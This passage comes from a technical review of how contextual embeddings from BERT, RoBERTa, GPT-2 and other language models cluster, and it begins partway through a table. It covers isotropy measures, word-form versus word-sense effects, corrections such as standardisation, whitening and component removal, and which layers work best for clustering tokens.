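| 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻²²⁰ | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 0.040 | 0.290 |
| 9 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.131 | 0.545 |
| 20 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.262 | 0.603 |

Centring the clusters makes BERT and RoBERTa embeddings much more isotropic, but not GPT-2 embeddings. Rajaee and Pilehvar note that this contradicts Cai and colleagues. In a plot of GPT-2's centred clusters, the vectors still lie along a line.

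The gains for BERT and RoBERTa may be smaller than they look, because I(W) also depends on scale. If the centred vectors follow a normal distribution with largest variance σ²max and smallest variance σ²min, then

I(W) ≈ exp(−(σ²max − σ²min)/2)

Halving every distance would divide both variances by four and raise I(W) from 0.010 to 0.32 without changing the shape of the cloud. Clusters are narrower than the layer as a whole, so some of the increase in I(W) within them must come from their smaller size.

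Local isotropy also doesn't show what a cluster contains. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that most of their clusters included punctuation such as full stops and commas. They then took groups of six sentences with the same structure but unrelated content, and looked at the nearest neighbours of full stops, commas, "the" and "of". The neighbours tended to come from sentences with the same structure. For example, the full stop after "A man is crying" may lie close to the one after "A woman is dancing", which has the same structure.

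### What people see in BERT's clusters

Dalvi and colleagues clustered BERT's last-layer embeddings with Ward's method, the hierarchical clustering described earlier, which arranges clusters in a tree. Their annotators judged most of a sample of these clusters meaningful. The researchers chose 1,000 clusters to avoid having many with over 1,000 tokens or fewer than five word types.

Three annotators saw each cluster's words in their original sentences. They judged whether the cluster was meaningful and whether it would stay meaningful if merged with its sibling, the nearest cluster in the tree. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.61 for the first question and 0.64 for the second. Of 187 clusters, 142 could merge with their siblings. In one pair of siblings, both clusters consisted of decimal numbers, but one held percentages and the other held sums of money.

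The annotators used 174 labels, and 152 of them described meaning, such as places in Germany or football players. The share of clusters based on meaning may be different, because categories of meaning are easy to divide into many narrow labels, while a single label can cover every cluster of hyphenated words.

The choice of data also made one-word clusters unlikely. Dalvi and colleagues left out grammatical words and any word that occurred only once or more than ten times. Each remaining word type had at most ten tokens, so a cluster of the average size, 210 tokens, had to contain at least 21 types. The result shows which words BERT groups together, but not whether common words would have formed clusters of their own.

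### How the clusters change with depth

Dalvi and colleagues matched the clusters in each layer to existing categories automatically, because annotating every layer by hand would have taken too much work. A cluster matched a category if at least 90% of its tokens belonged to that category, and it could match more than one category.

| Category | Layers with the most matches | Matches in layer 12, out of 1,000 |
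|---|---|---|
| Shared strings of letters | Layer 0, then a steady fall | 20 |
| Suffixes | Lower middle | 5 |
| WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning | Layer 0, then a fall after the middle | 39 |
| LIWC, a list of psychological word categories | Layer 0, then a fall after the middle | 15 |
| Parts of speech | Middle and upper | 297 |
| Semantic tags | Middle and upper | 96 |
| Grammatical roles (CCG tags) | Middle and upper | 87 |
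| Types of phrase | Middle and upper | 63 |
| Capitalisation | Upper | 229 |
| First word of the sentence | Last layers only | 35 |

The clusters therefore shift from spelling towards grammar. In the last layer, capitalisation matches almost six times as many clusters as WordNet does, and 35 clusters consist almost entirely of words that begin a sentence.

Dalvi and colleagues conclude that higher layers learn semantic relations. Their results for semantic tags support this, but their WordNet and LIWC results conflict with it, since clusters match those categories best at the input. How they labelled the tokens probably explains much of the conflict. They looked words up in WordNet and LIWC without regard to context, which favours layers that keep all occurrences of a word together. For the grammatical and semantic tags, they used classifiers built on BERT, which take context into account.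 WordNet matches may therefore fall in the upper layers because those layers group words by how a sentence uses them, not because they lose meaning. The classifiers may also share some of BERT's errors, which would favour the upper layers.

In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023) looked for a clustering algorithm that needs less memory than Ward's method. Ward's method stores the distance between every pair of tokens and needed about 450 gigabytes for 245,000 tokens, while K-means needed about 14 gigabytes for 906,000. The researchers formed 600 clusters. Among those with more than five word types, they counted a match when at least 95% of a cluster's words belonged to one category.

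On the same 245,000 tokens, 60.2% of the k-means clusters from BERT's last layer matched a part of speech, compared with 47.8% for Ward's method. With all 906,000 tokens, k-means reached 68.3% for BERT and 56.8% for RoBERTa. These figures are useful mainly for comparing the algorithms and provide little evidence about the original models, because Hawasly and colleagues first trained each model further to label parts of speech. This training pulls words with the same label together and greatly increased the number of matches in BERT's upper layers.

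They also clustered vectors from Llama-2-7B without this extra training. In layer 20, 27.5% of clusters matched a part of speech, and the clusters covered 55.6% of the parts of speech. Leaving out words that occurred fewer than five or more than 1,000 times reduced the share of matching clusters to 22.2% and coverage to 28.9%. A frequency filter can therefore greatly change which groups appear, although some of the loss in coverage is unavoidable because certain parts of speech, such as articles, consist almost entirely of very common words.

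### Word form or word sense?

A word form is the exact spelling in which a word appears, so "plane" and "planes" are two forms of one word. If clusters represented senses, "plane" and "planes" would share a cluster when they refer to aircraft, and "plane" in the geometrical sense would be in a different one.

Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, tested this with texts from two historical periods. The dataset's creators had derived sense groups from human annotators' judgements of how closely the uses of each target word were related. Laicher and colleagues clustered BERT's vectors for each target word separately with Ward's method, and used silhouette score to choose the number of clusters, from 2 to 10.

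They compared groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

ARI = (A − E)/(M − E)

A is the number of pairs of tokens that both groupings place together, E is the number expected by chance, and M is the average number of pairs that each grouping places together. Suppose there are 100 uses of "plane" and 100 of "planes" in each of two senses. If the algorithm makes one cluster for each form, the index is 1 when the clusters are compared with form and about 0 when they are compared with sense.

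The table shows the English results. For the last two columns, the researchers replaced the target word with its dictionary form before running BERT, so "planes" became "plane".

| Layers | Form, original text | Sense, original text | Form, after replacement | Sense, after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.907 | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.572 | 0.119 | 0.028 | 0.145 |
| 12 | 0.389 | 0.116 | 0.077 | 0.158 |
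| 9 to 12 | 0.334 | 0.150 | 0.051 | 0.163 |

In layer 1, the clusters group words almost entirely by form. The influence of form falls with depth, but in layer 12 it is still more than three times as strong as that of sense. The index between the human sense groups and word form is only 0.017, so overlap between form and sense does not explain this result.

Laicher and colleagues blame BERT's poor results largely on word form, but their data support this only in part. Replacing the target word removes most of the influence of form, yet agreement with the senses rises only from 0.150 to 0.163 in layers 9 to 12. Something else must also separate the tokens, possibly the historical period, which has an index of 0.082 in layer 12 after the replacement. The silhouette score may also contribute to the low agreement, since it favours the clearest split, whether or not that split reflects sense.

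Word form distorts results more when researchers use clusters to detect changes in meaning. They compare how a word's tokens are distributed across clusters in each period, so a new spelling can look like a new sense. In the German texts, for example, the old spelling "Ackergeräth" (farm equipment) and the modern "Ackergerät" formed separate clusters. After the replacement, the rank correlation between predicted and annotated change in German rose from 0.123 to 0.624 in layer 12, while the clusters' agreement with the senses rose only from 0.119 to 0.161. In English, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.205 to 0.168.

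Verbs show a similar pattern in all three models. Rajaee and Pilehvar took verbs with several meanings from SemCor, a collection of about 37,000 sentences with labelled word senses, and measured straight-line distances between occurrences of the same verb.

| Model | Same tense, same meaning | Same tense, different meaning | Different tense, same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 48.82 | 48.19 | 50.86 |
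| BERT | 13.44 | 14.24 | 14.87 |
| RoBERTa | 5.89 | 6.31 | 6.86 |

A difference in tense separates two occurrences of a verb more than a difference in meaning does. In GPT-2, occurrences with different meanings are slightly closer than those with the same meaning. But these differences in distance are small compared with the distances themselves, so most of the variation between occurrences comes from something other than tense or meaning.

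When a word's form stays the same, clusters can follow its usage quite closely. Haket and Daniels (2024), in *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*, clustered the occurrences of 24 English words in recorded conversations, one word at a time. They appear to have used a single form of each word. They took the vectors from the last layer of BERT-large, with 40 tokens of context on each side, then reduced them with PCA and grouped them with a Gaussian mixture model.

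"Duty" formed five clusters:

- being on or off duty
- taxes on goods
- moral, social or legal obligations
- the phrase "call of duty"
- the phrase "heavy duty"

Some of these are senses, while others are set phrases where the neighbouring words are always the same. For other words, the clusters matched the uses less closely. "Planet" formed four clusters, but the researchers found six uses when they read the sentences. Of the nine clusters for "marriage", only those for same-sex marriage and the opera *The Marriage of Figaro* were distinct.

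Haket and Daniels got the best silhouette score for nearly every word when they kept just two dimensions. Scatter in extra dimensions lowers the silhouette score even when groups are easy to separate, so this result does not prove that two dimensions hold most of the information about usage. They also clustered each word separately, so the study cannot show whether "duty" in the sense of a tax lies closer to "tax" than to other uses of "duty".

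### Does masked-word training give every word its own cluster?

Meng and colleagues claim that BERT has one cluster for each vocabulary item, based on a theorem that masked-word training assumes a Gaussian mixture with one component per item. If they are right, an algorithm set to find 30,000 clusters would return mostly clusters that each contain occurrences of a single word.

The formula BERT uses for its predictions shows where such a result can come from. If h is the vector from which BERT predicts the word, the probability of vocabulary item i is proportional to

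exp(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is the item's output vector and bᵢ its bias. Now suppose that each item has a round cloud of vectors with centre μᵢ and a variance of 1 in every direction, and makes up a share πᵢ of the data. The probability that h belongs to cloud i is proportional to

πᵢ exp(−‖h − μᵢ‖²/2)

Expanding the square gives μᵢ · h − ‖μᵢ‖²/2 − ‖h‖²/2. The last term is the same for every item and cancels, so the two formulas agree if eᵢ = μᵢ and bᵢ = log πᵢ − ‖μᵢ‖²/2.

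This equivalence concerns how likely each word is for a given h, not where the vectors lie, so it does not show that they form 30,000 separate clusters. The clouds for "cat" and "dog" could overlap almost completely, in which case BERT could not reliably distinguish which word is missing. The formula also applies to the output of the prediction head, which transforms the layer-12 vectors further, and to the positions BERT has to predict during training, whereas researchers usually cluster layer-12 vectors of unmasked words.

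Meng and colleagues raise a more practical objection, which has better support. BERT's vectors contain grammatical information that can interfere with finding topics, since "play", "plays" and "playing" should belong to the same topic. The results on word form and verb tense show that this information is strong enough to shape clusters.

### Two opposite failures

Clusters don't show how a model organises words if each one repeats the corpus word distribution, as Thompson and Mimno feared, or, at the other extreme, if each contains only one word. A corpus with equal numbers of "guitar", "album", "army" and "troops" shows how the standard measures respond to each case.

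| Clusters | Word entropy of each cluster | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|
| Four, each with the same mix as the corpus | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| Two, one for music and one for war | 0.69 | 1 |
| Four, with one word each | 0 | 1 |
| Eight, two for each word | 0 | 0.5 |

Exclusivity detects clusters that repeat the corpus but not clusters that contain one word each, which get the same perfect score as the useful clusters for music and war. The size-weighted average of word entropy detects both. It is close to the entropy of the corpus, here 1.39, in the first case and close to 0 in the second.

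Average entropy can hide a mix of very small clusters and general ones, as with RoBERTa, so the spread of entropy across clusters also matters. Coherence helps little with one-word clusters because it compares several top words.

In the last row of the table, the algorithm has split each word into two clusters. The split might reflect differences in sense, sentence structure or historical period, and neither entropy nor exclusivity can distinguish between these. To do so, researchers need labels for each property and an index, such as the one Laicher and colleagues used, to compare those labels with the clusters.

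## Can an anisotropic layer be corrected before clustering?

Simple arithmetic can probably correct an anisotropic layer, and standardisation has the best evidence. Timkey and van Schijndel found that after standardisation, the last layers of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 matched human judgements of word similarity about as well as the middle layers. But they did not test clustering, and no published study seems to have corrected tokens from GPT-2's last layer or from RoBERTa and then re-clustered them.

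The available corrections treat different kinds of anisotropy.

| Correction | Effect on an off-centre cloud | Effect on uneven variance |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean | Removes the offset | None |
| Standardisation | Removes the offset | Equalises single coordinates, but not directions that combine several |
| Removing top components | Removes the offset | Deletes the directions with the most variance |
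| Whitening | Removes the offset | Equalises every direction |
| Rank correlation | Reduces the part due to a few large coordinates | Limits the influence of any one coordinate |
| Removing components cluster by cluster | Removes a separate offset for each cluster | Deletes each cluster's own top directions |

### Subtracting the mean

The simplest correction subtracts the shared vector m from every token vector. This does not affect ordinary k-means, because m cancels when one vector is subtracted from another.

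Subtracting the shared vector can change the clusters that spherical k-means finds. Before the subtraction, if the shared vector is long, the algorithm groups tokens roughly by the straight-line distance between their remainders. Afterward, it compares only the remainders' directions.

For example, suppose a layer has the shared vector (100, 0, 0), and three of its token embeddings are A = (100, 1, 0), B = (100, 10, 0) and C = (100, 0, 1). Before the subtraction, A has a higher cosine similarity to C (0.9999) than to B (0.996). Afterwards, A and B point in the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 1, while A and C are at right angles. The subtraction helps if A and B are about the same topic and B expresses it more strongly, but it does harm if what remains of A is so short that its direction is mostly noise.

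Each layer needs its own mean for centering, because the mean changes across layers. Adler and colleagues recommend subtracting the mean before computing cosine similarities. They found that the average of GPT-2's word-type centroids grows in length from 35 at the input to 379 in the last layer. In Gemma-2, it grows from 25 to 424.

### Standardisation

Standardisation also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

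zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate i over all tokens. Every coordinate then has mean 0 and variance 1, so a rogue dimension counts no more than any other. Unlike subtracting the mean alone, standardizing also changes the results of ordinary k-means.

In the earlier example of a collapse, one coordinate separated music from war, and a larger, unrelated coordinate hid the difference. Standardisation would give the two coordinates equal variance, which would only produce a tie between them. But real topics probably affect many coordinates. Suppose every music token is at (100, 1, 1, 1, 1, ±5) and every war token is at (100, −1, −1, −1, −1, ±5), where the last coordinate is again unrelated to the topic.

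| Correction | Cosine: same topic, opposite signs in the last coordinate | Cosine: different topics, same sign | Best two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 | 0.999 | +5 and −5 |
| Subtracting the mean | −0.72 | 0.72 | +5 and −5 |
| Standardisation | 0.60 | −0.60 | Music and war |
| Removing the top component | 1 | −1 | Music and war |
| Whitening | 0 | 0 | Tie |

After standardisation, the topic has a total variance of 4 across its four coordinates and the unrelated property has a variance of 1, so the clusters follow the topic. (The first coordinate is constant, so it can't be divided by its standard deviation and stays at 0 after its mean is subtracted.) Standardisation works here because the topic takes up more coordinates than the unrelated property. If the unrelated property were spread over ten coordinates, it would determine the clusters even after standardisation.

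Standardisation does not make a point cloud isotropic as IsoScore measures it. It gives each coordinate unit variance but does not remove the correlation between coordinates, so points on a diagonal line in a plane still lie on a diagonal line afterwards.

### Removing the top components

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed a correction for static word vectors such as those of word2vec and GloVe:

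1. Subtract the average vector.
2. Use PCA to find the D perpendicular directions u₁, …, u_D with the most variance.
3. Subtract the part of each vector that lies along those directions.

If ṽ is a vector after the first step, the result is

v′ = ṽ − Σᵢ (uᵢ · ṽ)uᵢ

Mu and Viswanath's printed formula for the third step uses the original vector v in the brackets instead of ṽ. As written, it adds the same extra vector, −Σᵢ (uᵢ · m)uᵢ, to every word. This doesn't affect ordinary k-means, but for spherical k-means it restores part of the shared direction.

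"All-but-the-Top" suggests removing about one direction for every 100 dimensions, or seven or eight for BERT-base. The number matters because, in the worked example, removing one direction leaves only the topic and removing two leaves nothing.

Mu and Viswanath also tested the method on clustering. They used ordinary k-means to sort words into known categories, such as animals, and measured purity.

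| Test | word2vec, before | word2vec, after | GloVe, before | GloVe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 402 concepts, 21 categories | 54.4% | 57.7% | 64.2% | 65.4% |
| 44 concepts, 6 categories | 75.0% | 84.1% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| 83 concepts, 10 categories | 72.0% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 86.6% |

The gains must come from removing the top directions, since subtracting the mean does not affect ordinary k-means (unless the researchers scaled the vectors to length 1 before clustering). But the tests are small, and the improvement for word2vec in the second row amounts to four words. The tests also use one fixed vector per word, so they provide little evidence about tokens in context.

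### Whitening

Whitening rescales every direction to the same variance. It subtracts the mean, computes the covariance matrix Σ and multiplies each vector by the inverse square root of that matrix:

z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − m)

Whitening centres the embeddings and makes their covariance matrix the identity, so their IsoScore is 1. The versions of whitening differ only by a rotation, so k-means and spherical k-means find the same clusters with any of them.

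Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, whitened vectors from seven models before measuring social biases with cosine similarity. They computed the mean and covariance from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. For GPT-2's last layer, whitening reduced the mean cosine from 0.997 to 0.001. Subtracting the mean alone would usually bring it close to zero, so this drop does not show that whitening's rescaling step was necessary. Scores on standard tests of semantic similarity also improved for the highly anisotropic models, which is better evidence that whitening helped.

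Over 30% of the 70 bias tests changed from significant to non-significant or the reverse, so the choice of correction can change a study's conclusions.

Whitening may be less suitable for clustering than standardisation. In the worked example, the four topic coordinates always change together, so they form a single direction with a variance of 4. Whitening reduces that variance to 1, the same as that of the unrelated coordinate, so the topic loses the advantage that standardisation gave it.

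### Which words should supply the mean and variance?

A mean can weight word types equally or by how often they occur. The choice makes a large difference because "the" makes up about 6% of English text but is only one entry in the vocabulary.

Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, showed that frequency weighting works much better for static word vectors. If p(w) is the share of tokens that belong to word type w and v(w) is its vector, the weighted mean and covariance are

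m = Σ p(w) v(w)

Σ_p = Σ p(w) (v(w) − m)(v(w) − m)ᵀ

The rest of the procedure is ordinary whitening. On the STS Benchmark, which compares computed sentence similarities with human ratings, GloVe's score rose from 46.2 to 52.2 with equal weights and to 66.9 with frequency weights.

Computing the mean and covariance of contextual embeddings over all tokens requires no explicit word weights, because common words already contribute more vectors. Yokoi and colleagues compared this with an approximation of weighting every word equally.

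| Model | No correction | Whitening, types weighted equally | Whitening over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 63.8 | 60.5 | 64.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 60.8 | 61.3 | 65.6 |

For BERT, whitening with equal weights is worse than no correction at all.

Researchers who filter out frequent words before clustering, as Thompson and Mimno did, should probably compute the mean and variance after filtering. Otherwise, full stops and words like "the" affect the correction, and the remaining tokens' vectors are neither centred nor equal in variance across dimensions. Similarly, Yokoi and colleagues found that using word frequencies from the test data itself improved scores for static vectors.

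### Ranks instead of values

Rank correlation reduces the influence of rogue dimensions without corpus statistics. It replaces each value in a vector with its rank among that vector's 768 values, then computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks of two vectors. For clustering, one could subtract the average rank, 384.5, from every rank and run spherical k-means on the result.

However large a rogue dimension is, it can only have the highest or lowest rank. The most that one of n coordinates can add to a rank correlation is

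3(n − 1)/(n(n + 1))

With 768 coordinates, a single coordinate can contribute at most about 0.004 to a rank correlation, whereas the top coordinate in BERT's layer 11 contributes 0.447 to the mean cosine. But rank correlation does not remove a shared vector that is spread over many coordinates. If the means of most coordinates differ from one another by more than each coordinate varies across tokens, the coordinates have nearly the same rank order in every token, and the tokens still look alike.

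Parupudi compared 19 similarity measures, including rank correlation, on sentence vectors from 19 models. The table shows how much better or worse some of them matched the labels than cosine similarity did, as an average difference in rank correlation.

| Measure | Nine models with concentrated variance | Other ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | +0.053 | 0.000 |
| Canberra distance | +0.051 | −0.004 |
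| Manhattan distance | +0.028 | −0.001 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Dot product | −0.152 | −0.019 |

Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, and Canberra distance first divides each difference by the sum of the two values' absolute values. A single large coordinate influences both less than it influences Euclidean distance, which squares the differences. Scaling every vector to length 1 hardly changed the gains, so the results did not depend on vector length.

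These results suggest that switching from spherical to ordinary k-means will not fix a layer with concentrated variance, since ordinary k-means uses Euclidean distance. Clustering with Manhattan distance might help more, but Parupudi did not test clustering.

With cosine similarity, the nine models' average correlation with the labels was 0.324, compared with 0.602 for the other ten. Using a better measure raised the nine models' average by 0.053, which is only about a fifth of the difference.

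Changing the measure and correcting the vectors seem to solve the same problem. In GPT-2, removing the ten directions with the most variance reduced the best alternative measure's advantage from 0.148 to 0.016.

### Removing components cluster by cluster

Rajaee and Pilehvar argue that different parts of the space have different dominant directions, so removing the same directions from the whole layer is not ideal. Their method groups the tokens with k-means, then subtracts the mean and removes the top components of each cluster separately. They compared this with removing top components from the whole layer. The table shows the average rank correlation with human ratings over seven sentence-similarity datasets, multiplied by 100.

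| Model | No correction | Whole layer | Cluster by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 35.7 | 59.2 | 61.8 |
| BERT | 56.4 | 63.9 | 65.9 |
| RoBERTa | 52.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |

Removing the top components produces most of the improvement. Removing them separately for each cluster adds about two more points, and did better in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. Rajaee and Pilehvar chose each model's settings on the development set of one of the seven datasets, which may have slightly favoured the corrected versions.

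The correction also reduced the influence of verb tense. Afterwards, in all three models, occurrences of a verb that differed in meaning were slightly farther apart than occurrences that differed in tense (10.50 versus 10.32 in BERT, for example). In GPT-2, the average distance between occurrences with the same tense and meaning fell from 48.82 to 9.32, so the correction must have removed roughly 96% of the variation between them, measured by squared distance.

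This method has a serious drawback if the aim is to cluster the corrected vectors, because subtracting each cluster's own mean centers all the clusters at the origin. If the first k-means run had separated music from war, the correction would erase that difference. Adding each cluster's mean back after removing its top components might solve this, but Rajaee and Pilehvar did not evaluate the method as preparation for a second clustering.

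### Late layers after standardisation

Timkey and van Schijndel compared four corrections in every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They used four datasets, containing 1,894 words and 4,577 word pairs in total, in which people had rated how similar the words in each pair were. For each word, they averaged its vectors from 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. They measured the rank correlation between the human ratings and the similarities each model gave for the same pairs.

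| Correction | Result |
|---|---|
| Standardisation | Best overall; improved all layers except the early ones in BERT |
| Subtracting the mean | Large gains in most layers, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Removing the top seven components | Generally good, but poor in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa |
| Rank correlation | Improved every layer of every model, but often less than standardisation or removing components |

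Mean subtraction failed in GPT-2's last layer because it leaves the high variance of the rogue dimensions unchanged, as in the worked example.

After simple corrections, the late layers matched human judgements as well as the middle layers or better. The late layers still contained general information about words, but a few coordinates had prevented cosine similarity from reflecting it. Earlier studies had found that the uncorrected last layers match human judgements poorly, and some researchers had concluded that these layers specialise in the training task and lose this information.

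This finding makes it plausible that GPT-2's last layer can also produce good clusters, but word similarity is an easier test. Averaging 200 or more vectors for each word removes nearly all the variation due to context, while a clustering algorithm must handle that variation in every token. The test also cannot show whether a layer separates different senses of a word, because each word has only one averaged vector.

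The results for removing components conflict. In GPT-2's last layer, Timkey and van Schijndel found no significant improvement however many components they removed, whereas Rajaee and Pilehvar, and separately Parupudi, found large improvements for GPT-2. The latter two studies compared sentences rather than words. Sentence averages include punctuation and the first token, so their top components may capture different information from those of averaged word vectors.

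### What a correction can destroy

High-variance directions often contain linguistic information. Mu and Viswanath found that the top two components of static word vectors reflect word frequency, and the components that Rajaee and Pilehvar removed contained information about tense and sentence structure. Removing this information may help when clustering by topic but would harm a study of grammar. In Parupudi's ten models without concentrated variance, removing ten directions slightly reduced the match between cosine similarity and the labels, by 0.014 on average.

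Whitening can also amplify noise. Suppose the four topic coordinates in the worked example each have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One direction then carries the topic, and three carry only noise. After standardisation, noise makes up less than 1% of the total variance. After whitening, all five directions have equal variance, so noise makes up at least 60% of the total.

The problem is worst in small samples. If you whiten 200 occurrences of a word with their own mean and covariance, every pair normally ends up the same distance apart, so no clustering algorithm could find groups. The 200 points span at most 199 directions, and they can have equal variance in all 199 only if all the distances are equal, as they are for three points in an equilateral triangle. The same happens with any sample of up to 769 tokens in 768 dimensions. Researchers can avoid this by taking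 the mean and covariance from a much larger sample or by first reducing the vectors to a few dimensions.

Standardisation has a milder version of the noise problem because it enlarges coordinates that hardly vary, but not the small differences between correlated coordinates.

Any correction based on corpus statistics depends on the texts chosen. For example, if researchers standardise embeddings from two historical periods separately, they remove any overall shift between the periods, including a real change in topics. Using the same mean and standard deviation for both periods would preserve the shift.

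More isotropic vectors are not always better for clustering. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, studied models that produce different vectors depending on the task named in the prompt. For the model gte-Qwen2, clustering prompts gave less isotropic vectors (IsoScore 0.006) than sentence similarity prompts did (0.078). Keeping only 128 of the model's 3,584 coordinates lowered its clustering score by 0.8 points. Whitening such vectors would give thousands of nearly unused directions the same weight as the few that separate the groups.

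*On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* notes that earlier methods for making transformers more isotropic brought only small gains on some tasks, and its own results cast doubt on whether such methods are useful.

### The missing clustering test

The closest existing tests leave out the important case of token embeddings from layers that cluster poorly. Thompson and Mimno clustered token embeddings but applied PCA only to layers that already clustered well. Aharoni and Goldberg clustered sentences, and Ait-Saada and Nadif clustered whole documents.

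The missing experiment is to repeat Thompson and Mimno's procedure on GPT-2's last layer and RoBERTa's last three layers, once with only the mean subtracted and once with standardised vectors. If a few high-variance coordinates caused the poor clusters in GPT-2, standardisation should bring exclusivity close to the level of layer 11, while subtracting the mean should change little. If standardisation also failed, the unrelated variation would probably be spread over many coordinates.

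## Which layers are usable for analysis, and how can a researcher check?

BERT's layers 10 to 12 and GPT-2's layer 11 are the safest choices for clustering tokens without correction. Thompson and Mimno got poor clusters from GPT-2's last layer and from RoBERTa's last three layers. Most of the evidence on lower layers comes from tests of word similarity and word sense, where the best layer ranges from 0 to 11 depending on the test.

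### Evidence from clustering

The table's second column gives Thompson and Mimno's results. The third summarises studies by Dalvi and colleagues, Sajjad and colleagues, and Grindrod and Grindrod, who all used methods based on straight-line distance and were not looking for topics.

| Model and layers | Spherical k-means on uncorrected tokens | Other clusterings |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 0 to 9 | Not tested | Groups based on spelling at first, then increasingly on grammar |
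| BERT, 10 to 12 | Good | Mostly grammar; annotators judged 87% of layer-12 clusters meaningful |
| RoBERTa, 0 | Not tested | A third of clusters clearly united by meaning |
| RoBERTa, 1 to 9 | Not tested | About half of clusters matched a known category, averaged over the layers |
| RoBERTa, 10 to 12 | Poor | Included in the same average |
| GPT-2, 0 to 9 | Not tested | None |
| GPT-2, 10 | Mostly good | None |
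| GPT-2, 11 | Good | None |
| GPT-2, 12 | Poor | None |

A low mean cosine does not guarantee good clusters, so GPT-2's layers 7 to 9 need a trial run first, even though they have the lowest mean cosine in that model.

Thompson and Mimno also tried combining layers, and no combination improved the clusters.

### Word similarity favours early layers

Word similarity tests need one vector per word, so researchers must reduce a word's many contextual vectors to one. Ethayarajh used the first principal component of each word's vectors and tested the result on nine benchmarks, four of which are shown here. SimLex-999 and WS353 compare cosine similarities with human ratings, the Google test uses analogies, and BLESS tests whether words can be grouped into categories by their vectors.

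| Vectors | SimLex-999 | WS353 | Google | BLESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.194 | 0.339 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| BERT, layer 1 | 0.315 | 0.394 | 0.236 | 0.365 |
| BERT, layer 2 | 0.320 | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.365 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.221 | 0.319 | 0.175 | 0.370 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.233 | 0.325 | 0.184 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.174 | 0.176 | 0.052 | 0.220 |
| GPT-2, layer 2 | 0.135 | 0.171 | 0.045 | 0.245 |
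| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.126 | 0.165 | 0.031 | 0.270 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.140 | 0.113 | 0.020 | 0.225 |

BERT's first two layers did best on the ratings and analogies, and GPT-2 did poorly in every layer shown. Ethayarajh left out layers 3 to 10 because their results fell between those of layers 2 and 11. On BLESS, the test closest to clustering, BERT's layers hardly differed, and layer 11 scored highest of the four GPT-2 layers.

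GPT-2's low scores probably result more from the first principal component than from the model. Ethayarajh's variance figures suggest that the calculation subtracted the average of each word's vectors before finding this component. If so, the component is the direction in which a word's vectors vary most, rather than what they have in common. In GPT-2, rogue dimensions could make that direction similar for every word.

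Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, averaged each word's vectors instead, and GPT-2 did much better. The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings for each model's best layer, given in brackets. RG65 and SimVerb-3500 are two more sets of rated word pairs.

| Vectors | RG65 | WS353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
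|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| BERT | 0.70 (1) | 0.70 (1) | 0.50 (3) | 0.35 (3) |
| RoBERTa | 0.66 (0) | 0.69 (0) | 0.51 (0) | 0.42 (0) |
| GPT-2 | 0.52 (1) | 0.64 (0) | 0.45 (2) | 0.31 (6) |

GPT-2 beats GloVe on three of the four tests here, but in Ethayarajh's results it scored below GloVe on both WS353 and SimLex-999. GloVe's scores also differ between the two studies, so only comparisons within each study are reliable.

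The best layer also depends on how many sentences go into the average. On SimVerb-3500, BERT's best layer was 1 with 10,000 sentences (roughly 5 per word), 3 with 100,000 (roughly 50 per word) and 4 with a million (roughly 500 per word). In the 24-layer version of BERT, the best layer for SimLex-999 moved from 1 to 15 when the sentences increased from 100,000 to a million. Bommasani and colleagues explain that vectors in later layers vary more with context, and averaging removes this variation. Token clustering uses each occurrence separately, so it does not get this benefit.

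These tests also use uncorrected cosine similarity, which disadvantages layers with rogue dimensions. RoBERTa did best at layer 0 on all four tests, just before its mean cosine rises sharply. Timkey and van Schijndel found that, after standardisation, late layers matched human ratings about as well as middle ones. Early layers therefore do better at least partly because of anisotropy.

Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, also found that lower layers performed better in BERT models for six languages. Averaging layers 0 to 6 gave a correlation of 0.561 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.218 for the top six layers. The comparison may exaggerate this gap because the models received each word on its own, so the upper layers had no context to use.

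Averaging several lower layers usually beat any single layer, but the best number to average varied with the task and language. In GPT-2, a plain average would mostly reflect the later layers because their vectors are much longer, so researchers should rescale each layer before averaging.

### Word senses favour later layers

Later layers are better for telling apart the senses of a word, which requires information about context. In *LMMS Reloaded*, Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados (2021) tested every layer of 14 models, including BERT and RoBERTa but not GPT-2. They averaged the vectors of each sense's labelled examples, then assigned each new token to the sense whose average vector had the highest cosine similarity to it.

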